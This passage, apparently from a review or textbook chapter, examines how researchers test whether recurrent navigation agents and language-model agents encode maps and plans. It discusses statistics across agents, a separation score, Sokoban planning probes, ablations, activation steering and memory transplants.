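The two methods can give different results when episodes follow a common pattern. In the shortcut maze, every successful episode starts below the corridor and ends at the goal, so a hidden state that only counted steps would predict position to some extent. Shifting the record breaks the link between time step and position, so the step counter would appear to encode position. Pairing different episodes at the same time step preserves that link. This is the relevant comparison for most questions about maps, because the true pairing has to beat a baseline that already includes elapsed time.

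### How many agents

The iSEE study by Dwivedi and colleagues tested its decoders on 20,000 time steps from only 42 episodes. The correlation of 0.45 for reachable space straight ahead would have a standard error of about 0.006 if all the test steps were independent, and about 0.12 if each episode counted as only one observation. The true standard error lies between these values. Resampling whole episodes with replacement and recalculating the score each time gives a reasonable estimate of it without guessing the number of independent steps.

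Recording more episodes from one agent makes the result more certain for that agent only. An agent trained in the same way from different random weights may have learned something else. Each trained network in the study had a single untrained counterpart, so each comparison is between just two networks, however many time steps it used. The gap between the trained and untrained object-seeking agents may well be typical, but the study can't show how much it would vary from one pair of networks to another.

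Units from one network aren't independent samples either, because they developed together from the same experience. Suppose a researcher averages some tuning score over $k$ units in each of $m$ agents. The standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{mk}}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation between agents and $\sigma_u$ the standard deviation between units of the same agent. With five agents of 64 units, $\sigma_a = 0.1$ and $\sigma_u = 0.3$, this comes to 0.048. Treating the 320 units as independent would give 0.018. Ten times as many units per agent would lower the true value only to 0.045, whereas five more agents would bring it down to 0.034.

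The number of agents also limits how strong the evidence can be. If training made no difference, the probability that three trained networks would all score higher than three untrained ones is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six score highest. The probability is 1 in 252 with five of each, and 1 in 2 with one of each, however large the difference in scores.

Measuring the same agents at more checkpoints is no substitute for training more agents. Liu and Borisyuk plot shortcut use against episode length with one point for each agent at each checkpoint. Each agent contributes up to 36 points, all from one learning curve. Almost everything about an agent changes steadily as it trains, so any two measurements from the same agent are likely to correlate over training, much like the two random walks. Comparing agents at the same checkpoint removes this shared trend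 and leaves one point per agent.

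## Testing whether activity encodes the route ahead

An agent halfway across the shortcut maze may be heading for the gap or for the permanent entrance. Its position can be the same in both cases, so a hidden state that encoded only position would be the same too. But if the agent has already settled on a route, its hidden state might differ. Liu and Borisyuk found that hidden states do differ between the two routes, increasingly so over training, and concluded that their agents encode a planned path. The difference seems real, but a record of the path so far could also produce it.

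### Grouping hidden states by stage of the journey

Liu and Borisyuk treated the activity of all 64 GRU units at each time step as a point in a 64-dimensional space. They plotted these points in two dimensions with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which tries to keep close neighbours together. They then grouped the plotted points using k-means with $k = 4$ and marked the agent's position in the maze at each group's time steps.

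In well-trained agents, the groups often matched stretches of the journey, although k-means was given no position data. Groups rarely mixed time steps in the corridor with those on the floor below it. They also often separated long-route episodes from shortcut episodes.

Some of this would happen in almost any recurrent network. Because hidden states change slowly, UMAP tends to draw an episode as a continuous strand, and cutting strands into four pieces gives stretches of a journey. The plot also distorts larger distances, so the space between two groups is a poor guide to how different their activity is. Liu and Borisyuk used the plots to get ideas but took their measurements in the original 64 dimensions.

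### The separation score

The plots suggested four sets of time steps. The *pre-entrance* set contains the steps below the corridor in episodes where the agent later uses the permanent entrance, and the *pre-shortcut* set contains those in episodes where it later goes through the gap. The *post-entrance* and *post-shortcut* sets contain the steps inside the corridor in the corresponding episodes.

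To measure how far apart two sets $U$ and $V$ are, Liu and Borisyuk pair up their points so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. Each point can belong to only one pair. Every point in the smaller set gets a partner, while some points in the larger set may go without. The score is a normalised form of the Wasserstein distance:

$$W = \frac{\tilde W}{N D}, \qquad \tilde W = \min_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert$$

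where $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ is the largest distance between any two points in the whole activation space.

Take $U = \{(0,0), (1,0)\}$ and $V = \{(0,1), (1,1), (5,5)\}$, and suppose these five points are the whole recording. The best pairing joins $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, each at distance 1, so $\tilde W = 2$ and $N = 2$. The largest distance, from $(0,0)$ to $(5,5)$, is 7.07, so the score is $2 / (2 \times 7.07) \approx 0.14$.

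The point $(5,5)$ has no partner and affects the score only through $D$. Without it, $D$ would be 1.41 and the score 0.71. One outlying hidden state anywhere in a recording can therefore make every pair of sets look closer together. Dividing by the median distance between points would be safer.

Leaving points unpaired causes a bigger problem when the sets differ in size. Suppose a single unit's activity is always 0 on the way to the gap, while on the way to the entrance it is 0 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise. With one shortcut step and entrance steps at 0, 10, 10 and 10, the shortcut step pairs with the 0 and the score is 0. With four shortcut steps, three of them have to pair with a 10, and the score is $30/(4 \times 10) = 0.75$. The unit behaves the same way in both recordings. (The standard Wasserstein distance gives each set a total weight of 1 and spreads it over the points.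 After division by $D$, it would be 0.75 both times.)

In the shortcut maze, the sizes of the two sets depend on how often the agent takes the shortcut. An agent that takes the open shortcut 10% of the time contributes 5 shortcut episodes and up to 95 long-route episodes, while one that always takes it contributes 50 of each. The score can therefore rise with shortcut use simply because the smaller set has grown.

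### What happens to the score during training

Liu and Borisyuk focus on the pre-entrance and pre-shortcut sets, whose positions overlap. This pair separated more over training than any other, and its separation correlated best with shortcut use. The separation increased steadily, without the early dip they saw in landmark sensitivity.

The researchers recognise that the rise could come from changes in what the agent sees. A well-trained agent uses the entrance only when the pink wall is there, while an agent early in training sometimes takes the long route even when the shortcut is open, which makes its two sets more alike.

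They offer three pieces of evidence against this. In agents trained at $p = 0.8$, separation kept rising after shortcut use had levelled off at about 90%. Separation also increased with skill when they used only open episodes, which have no pink wall, and when every network followed the same prescribed trajectories.

The prescribed version is the most convincing, partly because it fixes both the observations and the sizes of the sets. Training evidently increases the difference between the GRU's responses to the two kinds of path. But the differences between agents trained at different $p$ shrank or disappeared in both the open-only and prescribed analyses. Some of the original link with shortcut use must therefore have come from behaviour, as Liu and Borisyuk acknowledge.

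Liu and Borisyuk also calculated the score separately for landmark-sensitive units (those with a landmark score above 20) and for the rest. The landmark-sensitive units separated the two routes better, even in open episodes, when there was no landmark. They suggest that these units may matter for navigation in general, or that the landmark score happens to pick out units that carry useful information.

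A less interesting explanation is that the two scores partly measure the same thing. In a skilled agent, a unit that responds only to heading can get a high landmark score, and its activity also differs between routes. Computing the landmark score on one fixed route would remove the overlap.

### A plan or a record of the path

The prescribed trajectories rule out changes in behaviour, but they weaken the case for a plan because the network does not choose where to go during the replay. When it chooses its own route, a late $p = 0.8$ agent nearly always takes an open shortcut. The replay sometimes walks it to the entrance with the shortcut open. If its hidden state encoded its own intended route, it should encode "through the gap" on both kinds of path, at least until the replay has taken it so far that the entrance is the better choice. Training should then bring the hidden states from the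 two kinds of path closer together, but they moved apart.

Something other than the agent's own plan must explain much of this. The path already travelled is one candidate. Heading is another, since agents going to the entrance and agents going to the gap usually face different ways at the same spot, so the distances along their sight lines differ. The next action is a third, because the policy takes the GRU's state as input and has to turn or go forward at different places on the two routes.

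A GRU's state depends only on its starting value and its inputs, so a plan held there is also a product of history. A useful test is therefore whether activity follows the part of the past that affects where the agent will go next. If it does, different histories should produce similar activity when, and only when, they lead to the same future.

Three comparisons would help, and none requires training new agents.

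One test returns control to the agent partway along a prescribed path. The experimenter copies the simulator state and the agent's hidden state at that step, then lets the policy run and records which route it takes. This is repeated several times because the policy samples its actions. Each step then has two labels, the prescribed route and the route the agent would choose from there, and the informative steps are those where the two disagree.

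Another test uses the last stretch of the corridor, from the gap to the goal. Both routes include this stretch, and the path left to travel is the same whichever route the agent took, so activity that encodes only the route ahead should not differ between routes here. Liu and Borisyuk's post-entrance and post-shortcut sets already contain the data for this test.

The remaining comparison uses steps below the corridor. It pairs each pre-entrance step, where possible, with a pre-shortcut step that is within 10 units and 0.2 radians (one move and one turn) and at which the policy gives the actions similar probabilities. The baseline uses pairs matched in the same way, but with both steps from the same set and from different episodes.

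| Comparison | If activity encodes the route ahead | If it records the path so far | If it encodes only heading or next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay heads for the entrance, released agent goes to the gap | Resembles shortcut steps | Resembles entrance steps | Depends on heading and action at that step |
| Last stretch of the corridor, with heading matched | No separation | Separation | No separation |
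| Steps below the corridor, with position, heading and next action matched | Separation | Separation | No separation |

A real network will probably show a mixture. Researchers also need to compare the released agent's choice with a prediction based only on position and heading, because an agent next to the gap will usually go through it whatever its memory contains.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

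Much stronger evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays it on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent is model-free, which means its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the effects of its actions.

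Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three LSTM layers whose memory is laid out like the board. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them from the square's neighbourhood. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Separation between two sets of hidden states is at most evidence that the agent forms plans.

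The researchers probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the episode ended.

The main probe is linear and receives only the 32 numbers for the square in question. With five possible answers it has 160 weights, far too few to find a route across the board by itself. Most squares get the answer "never", so Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1. For each answer, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right (precision $P$) with the share of true cases it finds (recall $R$):

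$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers. If 80% of squares are "never", a probe that always outputs "never" is 80% accurate but has a macro F1 of only 0.18.

Probes on the agent's memory did far better than probes on the raw board. Giving the memory probes a 3 by 3 patch hardly improved them, so the information about a square is stored at that square. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional arrow missing.

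The agent's history can explain much less here, because the agent sees the whole board and many of the pushes that the probe predicts are on squares that no box has yet crossed. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks with nothing new to see, and the probe's predictions improved from tick to tick. The score measures agreement with what the agent did later, so this could mean only that the agent was settling on a plan. But agents of this type also solve more levels when they get extra time, so the plans probably improve too.

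Then they changed the plans. If $g_{x,y}$ is the memory at a square and $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for answer $k$, they set

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

In one group of levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short path, and the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long path. In another group, the agent could move a box along a short path or a long one.

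| Interventions on the third layer | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box along the long path | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For the agent's path, the random vectors' results had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points between sets of vectors, so the box result is the cleaner comparison. The 200 levels of each kind were also reflections and rotations of only 25 designs.

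The researchers repeated the "never" signal at every step, so it acted rather like a wall that existed only in the agent's memory. The intervention gave the agent only one direction, and the agent had to work out the rest of the long route. Probes showed the new route forming in the agent's memory before the agent had followed it. This is close to what one would expect if the agent uses these representations to plan.

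### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had also found a plan in a DRC network. The plan predicted actions about 50 steps ahead and affected behaviour. Their agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute before pushing a box.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that much of the plan is visible in single channels. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that each layer stores at every square. In a "box right" channel, for instance, activity is high on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They identified 59 such path channels among the 96 channels in the three layers.

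Some path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict later moves. This division helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel for the second crossing becomes active well in advance, while the short-term channel becomes active only after the first box has gone through. Neither the next action nor the path so far could explain this early signal for the second push.

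To test whether the agent relies on the stored plan, the researchers set a channel's previous value to zero and recomputed its activity. The channel could still respond to the current board but could not carry anything over. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing this to a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

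The weights show how the network builds a plan. Some start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Others extend a segment one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a segment that has run into them and erases its last few squares, so that another route can replace it. When segments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

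This account also led to a successful prediction. The agent had trained on 10 by 10 boards, where long paths are rare. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. They analysed one network in detail and found the same kinds of channel and weights in four others.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists findings like these as predictions to test in planning agents. One prediction is that the representations should predict several steps ahead, not only the next action. The separation score in the shortcut maze does not test this. Decoding the agent's position 5, 10 and 20 steps later from the representations would test it, provided the decoder outperformed one given the current position, heading and next action.

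Sokoban is a favourable case for finding plans, though. The board is fully visible, a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable, and the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, which makes a plan easy to store and find. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network without recurrent memory, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The GRU in the shortcut maze has no built-in spatial layout, so failing to find a plan in it with the same probes would be only weak evidence that it has none.

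### Short plans in a robot and a language model

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to the usual navigation agent, a physical robot in a real building. They recorded 262 episodes with the robot, whose policy has a GRU memory. A probe on that memory could predict the robot's position and heading over the next 20 steps, about 6 seconds. They describe the robot's plans as somewhat precise over a limited horizon.

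Six seconds is long enough to include a turn around an obstacle, but a moving robot's near future also depends on its speed and on what is in front of it. The most informative moments to test are therefore just before it swerves or turns back, when extrapolating its current motion predicts the wrong path. Janny and colleagues found no correct long-term plans and describe the agent as having a kind of tunnel vision, although they did find that its value estimates relate to longer-term planning. But a value is a single number, so it can drop when a route turns out to be blocked without encoding another route.

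Simmons-Edler and colleagues report a longer horizon of 50 to 100 steps for their foraging agents that predict position, and interpret it as a capacity for planning. Like their decoding of the past, this result needs to be compared with prediction from the current position alone.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses the activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model moving through a grid world, to decode its next $N$ actions in order. A small two-layer decoder did best overall. Using activity from after the model had written out its reasoning, it got 66% right for a single action. Larger decoders did not consistently beat smaller ones, which suggests that the decoder was not solving the maze itself.

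More information about the longer route could be recovered from activity before the written reasoning than from later activity. This is surprising if the model works out its route while reasoning. The paper suggests that reasoning shifts activity towards choosing the next move.

The chance level of $0.25^N$ for predicting $N$ actions is too low a baseline for claiming that the agent has a plan, because a decoder can beat it using only the direction of the goal. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, such a decoder can guess between two moves instead of four. Its chance of predicting four actions correctly is $0.5^4$, or 6.3%, compared with 0.4% for $0.25^4$.

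### Loops in recurrent policies

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solve the same maze repeatedly and keep their hidden state between attempts, as in Li and Liu's earlier work. Once an agent settles on a route, its hidden state follows a closed loop each time it runs the maze. Li, Wu and colleagues found these loops in simple recurrent networks, GRUs and a newer design called Mamba, both in mazes and in several video games.

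The researchers tested whether similar routes have similar hidden-state loops. They represented each route as an image whose brightness falls off with distance from the path, and each loop as the hidden state averaged over a lap. They compared the two with canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the hidden units and a weighted sum of the pixels that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for further, uncorrelated pairs. In trained agents, each of the first ten pairs had a correlation above 0.7. For Mamba agents in mazes, the distances between routes correlated at 0.95 with the distances between loops.

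Activity clearly varies systematically with the route. But on a practised loop, the route behind the agent is the same as the route ahead, so these correlations can't show whether the activity encodes where the agent is going or where it has been.

Li and colleagues collected the loops by Li and Liu's method of replaying one lap's observations, here from 100,000 random hidden states. Where a network is contractive, each step shrinks the difference between two hidden states by at least some factor $\lambda < 1$. If $h^*$ is the loop's state at the start of a lap and a lap takes $T$ steps, then after $k$ laps

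$$\lVert h_{kT} - h^* \rVert \le \lambda^{kT} \lVert h_0 - h^* \rVert$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the 1,000 warm-up steps of replay leave at most 0.004% of the original difference. Within such a region, the repeated observations alone determine the loop. A hidden state can therefore come to reflect a route just because the network has been shown that route many times.

The inequality holds only within one region, and different starting states ended on different loops. Most were what Li and colleagues call ghost orbits, stable loops on which the network would choose actions that don't match the route. Only the loops with matching actions were kept, as in Li and Liu's work.

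The discarded loops would help test whether the hidden states encode plans. A ghost orbit and a valid loop can come from the same 1,000 steps of observations, yet the network would act differently on them, so the recent path can't explain any difference between their hidden states. If only the valid loops match the shape of the route, the match is related to where the agent would go. If ghost orbits match it equally well, the match mostly reflects what the network has been shown.

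The study's control tests whether choosing the right next action is enough to produce the match. Li and colleagues generated random hidden states and adjusted each one until the output layer of an untrained network chose the same action as the trained agent. The correlations collapsed after the first three pairs, so the right next action is not enough. This control does not rule out an effect of history, because the states were adjusted noise and no network had received the trained agent's earlier observations. An untrained network that received the same observations would be the right control for that.

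A further experiment tested whether the agent uses this information. An agent that starts a maze with an empty memory typically needs about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When Li and colleagues started a new run with a hidden state from an agent that had already settled in the maze, it needed only about 50. The result was the same when they kept only the dimensions that correlated best with the route and randomised the others. When they randomised only the best-correlated dimensions, the agent needed about 250 steps again.

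The transferred state evidently guides where the agent goes next, which the separation score could not show. It may contain the practised route, or the position of the goal and some of the walls, from which the agent works out its moves as it goes. Blocking the practised route just before transferring the state would help distinguish these possibilities. An agent that remembers only the route should have to search again, while one that remembers the layout could take a detour.

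## Testing by intervention

A decoder can recover a variable from the hidden state even when the policy does not use it. To find out which variables an agent relies on, researchers have to change its hidden state and watch what it does next. They can hold chosen units constant, shift the hidden state in a chosen direction, or copy one agent's hidden state into another.

### Why readable information may go unused

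In the agents that Dwivedi and colleagues studied, a single linear layer turns the hidden state into one score per action, and the scores determine the action probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With $A$ actions there are $A - 1$ independent differences, each a weighted sum of the units. If an agent has six actions and 512 units, its next action depends on at most 5 directions in a 512-dimensional space. The hidden state can vary along the other 507 without immediately affecting the agent's choice of action.

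In an agent with two hidden units and two actions, the score for turning might exceed the score for going forward by $2h_1 - h_2$. If $h_1$ rises by 1 and $h_2$ by 2, this difference stays the same. A decoder that computes $h_1 + 2h_2$ could perfectly recover a variable stored along this direction, but the policy would not respond to that variable.

Information in a direction that the policy ignores may still matter later, because the recurrent layer feeds back into itself. A cue could stay in such a direction until the agent reaches a junction, then move into one that affects its actions. Experimenters therefore need to follow the agent for many steps after an intervention.

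The hidden state may contain some information that only the critic uses, because the critic and the policy share the GRU in the shortcut maze. Once training ends, the value estimate no longer affects the agent's behaviour, so a probe can still read this information but it has no influence on the route.

### Removing units

To "remove" a unit from a working network, experimenters usually hold it at a constant value $c_i$:

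$$\tilde h_{t,i} = m_i\, h_{t,i} + (1 - m_i)\, c_i$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for the removed units and 1 for the others. The altered state then goes to the policy and into the next update.

When a unit is removed by fixing its activity at a constant, the choice of constant affects the result. Suppose a unit's activity stays near 0.8 and its weight to "turn left" is 2. Setting the unit to zero lowers the score for turning left by 1.6 at every step, which cuts the odds of that action by a factor of five, even if the unit carries no information. To avoid this, Dwivedi and colleagues held each removed unit at its average over the training episodes.

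They removed units in order of their SHAP-ranked importance to a decoder and compared the results with removing random units. In the better object-seeking agent, removing just 10 of the units that ranked highest for predicting whether the target was visible cut SPL sharply, while removing 50 random units had little effect. As they removed more of the target-visibility units, the agent also began to fail more often.

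Removing the units that ranked highest for reachable space lowered SPL, though less than removing the target units did, yet it raised the success rate. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent explored more, which is plausible because SPL also penalises long routes. The intact agent succeeded in 45.8% of episodes with an SPL of 23%, so its successful routes were about 50% efficient. If success rose to 50% and efficiency fell to 40%, SPL would drop to 20% even though the agent found more objects. Success and path length are therefore worth reporting separately after an ablation.

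The results for the coordinate-seeking agent are even easier to misread. With no units removed, the tested version reached its target in 87.8% of episodes. Removing 50 random units, or the 50 that ranked highest for reachable space, had almost no effect. But removing the 50 units that ranked highest for distance from the *start* reduced success almost to zero, and episodes ran to the 500-step limit.

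This drop may not mean that the agent navigates by tracking how far it has come. Six of these units were also among the top 50 for distance to the *target*, and removing only those six also caused a drastic drop. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the agent failed because it had lost information about its distance to the target.

The overlap of six units is close to chance, since two random sets of 50 units out of 512 would share about $50 \times 50 / 512 \approx 5$. A unit's label indicates which variable a decoder used it to predict. The unit may also do other things, and any of them could explain why removing it hurts performance. Removing the other 44 units and keeping these six would show whether distance from the start matters at all.

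Removing one random set of units without harming performance proves little. According to Dwivedi and colleagues, about five units carry the target information in the coordinate-seeking agent, and a random set of 50 units has a 60% chance of missing all five. A better control uses many random sets and reports the full range of results. The random units should also vary about as much as the chosen ones, because holding a nearly constant unit at its average changes little.

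### Redundancy and unfamiliar activity

Dwivedi and colleagues found that removing about 10% of the units did no harm, which they interpret as a sign of redundancy. But those units may have done nothing. Redundant units carry information that the agent uses and that other units also carry.

Suppose an agent turns back from a passage when $h_1 + h_2 > 0.7$. Both units are 1 when the passage is blocked and 0 when it is open, and each averages 0.5. If an experimenter holds one unit at 0.5, the sum is 1.5 for a blocked passage and 0.5 for an open one, so the agent still chooses correctly. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Holding both units constant reveals their role, but the agent's behaviour then depends on the constant. It always turns back if both are held at 0.5, which makes the sum 1, and never turns back if both are held at 0.

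Redundancy can completely hide the effect of an intervention. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another. The two runs differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and no action was optimal in both. Copying one layer's activity changed the chosen action in none of 456 attempts, while copying all layers always changed it. In a control where the best action should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 cases. Copying every layer replaces so much of the computation that its success doesn't show where the relevant information is, but the results show that a layer-by-layer search can miss that information entirely.

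A small GRU has fewer places to store a second copy of the information an experimenter erases, but the agent can also recover that information from the maze. If the pink wall is still in view, the next observation can restore what was erased. To avoid this, the experimenter can hold the units constant for many steps or intervene only after the cue has left the agent's view.

Removal can also exaggerate a unit's importance. If a unit is always close to −0.9 or 0.9, its average may be 0, so setting it to its average gives the rest of the network a value it has never received from that unit. The agent may then fail because its hidden state is unfamiliar. Replacing the unit's activity with a value recorded at another moment keeps it within its normal range. When removing several units, taking all the replacement values from the same moment ensures that their combination also occurs naturally.

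### Perturbing directions in activity

If the information is spread over many units, it makes more sense to intervene on a direction than on single units. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, such as the normalised weights of a linear decoder, and $\bar h$ the average hidden state. An experimenter can remove what the state carries along $v$, or push the state along it:

$$h' = h - v\,v^\top (h - \bar h) \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

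The interventions on the Sokoban agent, which redirected its plans, were pushes of this kind.

Li and Liu used canonical correlation analysis to choose their directions. Their maze agent has a GRU with 128 units and reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 unfamiliar mazes. They represented each route as an image of 21 by 21 pixels. The analysis paired weighted sums of the units with weighted sums of the pixels, and the first ten pairs each had a correlation above 0.8.

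Chance correlations can be high in this kind of analysis because it adjusts so many weights. With 4,000 independent samples, each pairing 128 random numbers with 441 others, the best pair would have a correlation of about 0.5 in the data used to find it. Computing the correlations on held-out mazes would remove this inflation. A random control network also had strong correlations in the first three pairs, as in the later study by Li and colleagues, so the later pairs are better evidence of learning.

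Li and Liu write in their introduction that perturbing the most correlated directions doubles the agent's path length and halves its success. In their results section, they instead report the same transfer experiment and outcome as the later study. Randomising the key directions of a transferred hidden state raised the time the agent needed to settle on a good route from about 50 steps to the usual 250.

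The agent with the randomised state therefore did no worse than an agent new to the maze. This is good evidence that the key directions carried the benefit of the transfer. It does not show that the agent can't navigate without them, although the figures in the introduction would suggest that.

Randomising all the other directions instead left the benefit intact. If Li and Liu kept ten directions, they randomised 118, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But if activity varies more along the key directions, randomising them may move the hidden state further than randomising the same number of others. A matched control would shift the state by the same distance along ten random directions.

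*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows why this control matters. The study added a direction associated with a particular action to a language model's activity near the end of its reasoning, and the model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases. A random direction of the same length had the same success rate, so there was no sign that the chosen direction had a specific effect. Replacing all the activity in that part of the reasoning with activity from another run made the model switch to the other run's action in 20.8% of cases.

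The same study measures how often an intervention produced the intended action separately from how often it changed the action at all. Skipping part of one layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, more than any of the targeted methods. But skipping part of a layer has no intended result, so these changes may only show that the model was disrupted. Likewise, in a maze, an agent going to the other entrance is much better evidence than a drop in its performance.

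Pushes of equal length can differ in how unusual they are for the network. Suppose the hidden state has a standard deviation of 1 along the chosen direction and 0.01 along most others. A push of length 1 is then one standard deviation along the chosen direction but 100 along most others. The random push might do more harm for this reason alone. Running two random controls is safest, one matched for length and one matched for the number of standard deviations.

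The hidden state may also recover before the agent has to make a decision. Li and colleagues disturbed agents on practised routes and found that their activity returned to its usual loop. Recovery time depends on the network. At the exponent of −0.004 that Li and Liu report, a small disturbance would halve in about 170 steps. Disturbances in some directions may fade much faster, so a push that has no effect when applied once is worth repeating at every step.

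An intervention should also leave the rest of the hidden state alone. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a way to do this in robot policies that follow written instructions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state $h$ as a list of features $z$, then reconstructs the state from them, though not perfectly. Replacing $h$ with an edited reconstruction would therefore also introduce the reconstruction error. To avoid this, the method changes chosen features to get $z'$ and adds only the resulting difference:

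$$h' = h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z)$$

where $\text{Dec}$ is the step that turns features back into a hidden state. If the experimenter changes no features, the hidden state stays exactly as it was.

### Transplanting a memory

Wijmans and colleagues transferred a blind agent's entire memory to a second agent. The first agent walked from a start to a goal in an unfamiliar house. The second agent then began at the same start with the first agent's final memory and had to reach the same goal. It achieved an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent and 83.0% for an agent with a depth camera.

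The difference of 22 points overstates what the memory contributed. The researchers also trained second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network moved along the first agent's path. Both scored about 72%, so the trained memory added about 13 points. Part of the remaining difference comes from leaving out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed. The first agent's SPL would be about 66% over only its successful episodes.

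The transplanted memory helped just as much when the second agent had to go from the goal back to the start. A list of the first agent's actions would be less useful for the return trip, although a trained network could perhaps learn to reverse it.

To see how the second agent saved time, Wijmans and colleagues compared the two paths. For paths $A$ and $B$, let

$$D(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} d(a, b)$$

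be the average distance from a point on $A$ to the nearest point on $B$. If $A$ is the first agent's path and $B$ the second's, $D(A,B) - D(B,A)$ is large when the first agent made detours that the second left out. Suppose eight of the first agent's ten recorded points lie in a corridor that both agents used, and the other two lie in a side room, 1 and 2 metres from the second agent's path. Then $D(A,B) = 0.3$, $D(B,A) = 0$ and the difference is 0.3. The actual averages were 0.52 with the trained memory, 0.23 with the untrained memory and 0.21 with the empty one, so the trained memory clearly helped the second agent skip detours.

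Wijmans and colleagues also argue that the memory includes inferences about places the first agent never visited. In episodes where the first agent was less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on the way back. It might cut diagonally across a room whose sides the first agent had followed. But 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step of 0.25 metres, and an agent with an empty memory would also stray from the first agent's path. Comparing collisions in the unvisited places would be more informative. If the memory represents them as free space, an agent with the trained memory should collide less often there than one without it.

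In a further test, the second agent received no information about its position or heading, so it had to rely on the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. It still often completed trips of up to 5 metres. During training, these agents had received extra reward for turning towards the shortest path because they otherwise had trouble learning to turn around.

All of these second agents had trained with transplanted memories, so they had learned to read such memories. The second agent is in effect a decoder that outputs a path. The experiment shows that the memory contains information an agent can use to navigate, which is more than a decoded map can show. It doesn't show that the *first* agent used this information to reach its goal.

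Li and Liu's transfer experiment is more direct in this respect, because they put the hidden state back into the same trained network without further training. Any benefit therefore came from the way the policy already used its memory. But their agents had learned to keep their memory from one run to the next, whereas the blind agents always started with empty memory.

A comparable test for the blind agent could use two versions of a house, one with a doorway open and the other with it walled up. The agent would explore each version and then be led to the same position and heading, with the same goal. If it relies on its record of the layout, swapping the two memories at that point should make it avoid the open doorway or try to walk through the wall.

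### Shortening the memory

The memory-length test does involve the first agent's own policy. When Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the blind agent's memory from only the last $k$ observations, performance kept rising until $k$ reached about 1,000.

The agent's inputs always include its position and heading, so it can't lose track of where it is. But it might forget where it hit a wall, or which way it was going around an obstacle. Because the test removes all old information at once, it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

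The agent never trained with a shortened history, so its hidden state may differ from those it had in training. Wijmans and colleagues therefore consider the test an imprecise measure of how long the memory lasts.

They also trained new agents with a fixed memory length, which tests how much history the task requires. Shortening an existing agent's memory instead tests how much history that agent uses, and an agent may come to depend on information that another agent could do without.

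Studies that remove an input before training also can't show which information a particular hidden state supplies to the policy, because they compare separately trained networks. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) compared recurrent networks with and without the agent's previous action as an input. In a T-maze where the agent moves in compass directions, a GRU without this input did best. In a version where the agent has to turn and step forward, networks without the input failed to learn. Adding the action to the observation was not enough within 300,000 training steps, and the networks that succeeded had separate recurrent weights for each action. Whether a network needs its previous action as an input therefore depends on the task.

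Schlegel and colleagues also describe a different kind of "intervention", in which they force the agent's first actions in an episode. In preliminary results, a planned sequence of these interventions during training helped agents act on a cue after a longer delay. These interventions change the hidden state only by changing what the agent does and sees, so the experiment does not test what any part of that state is for.

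### An ablation for the shortcut maze

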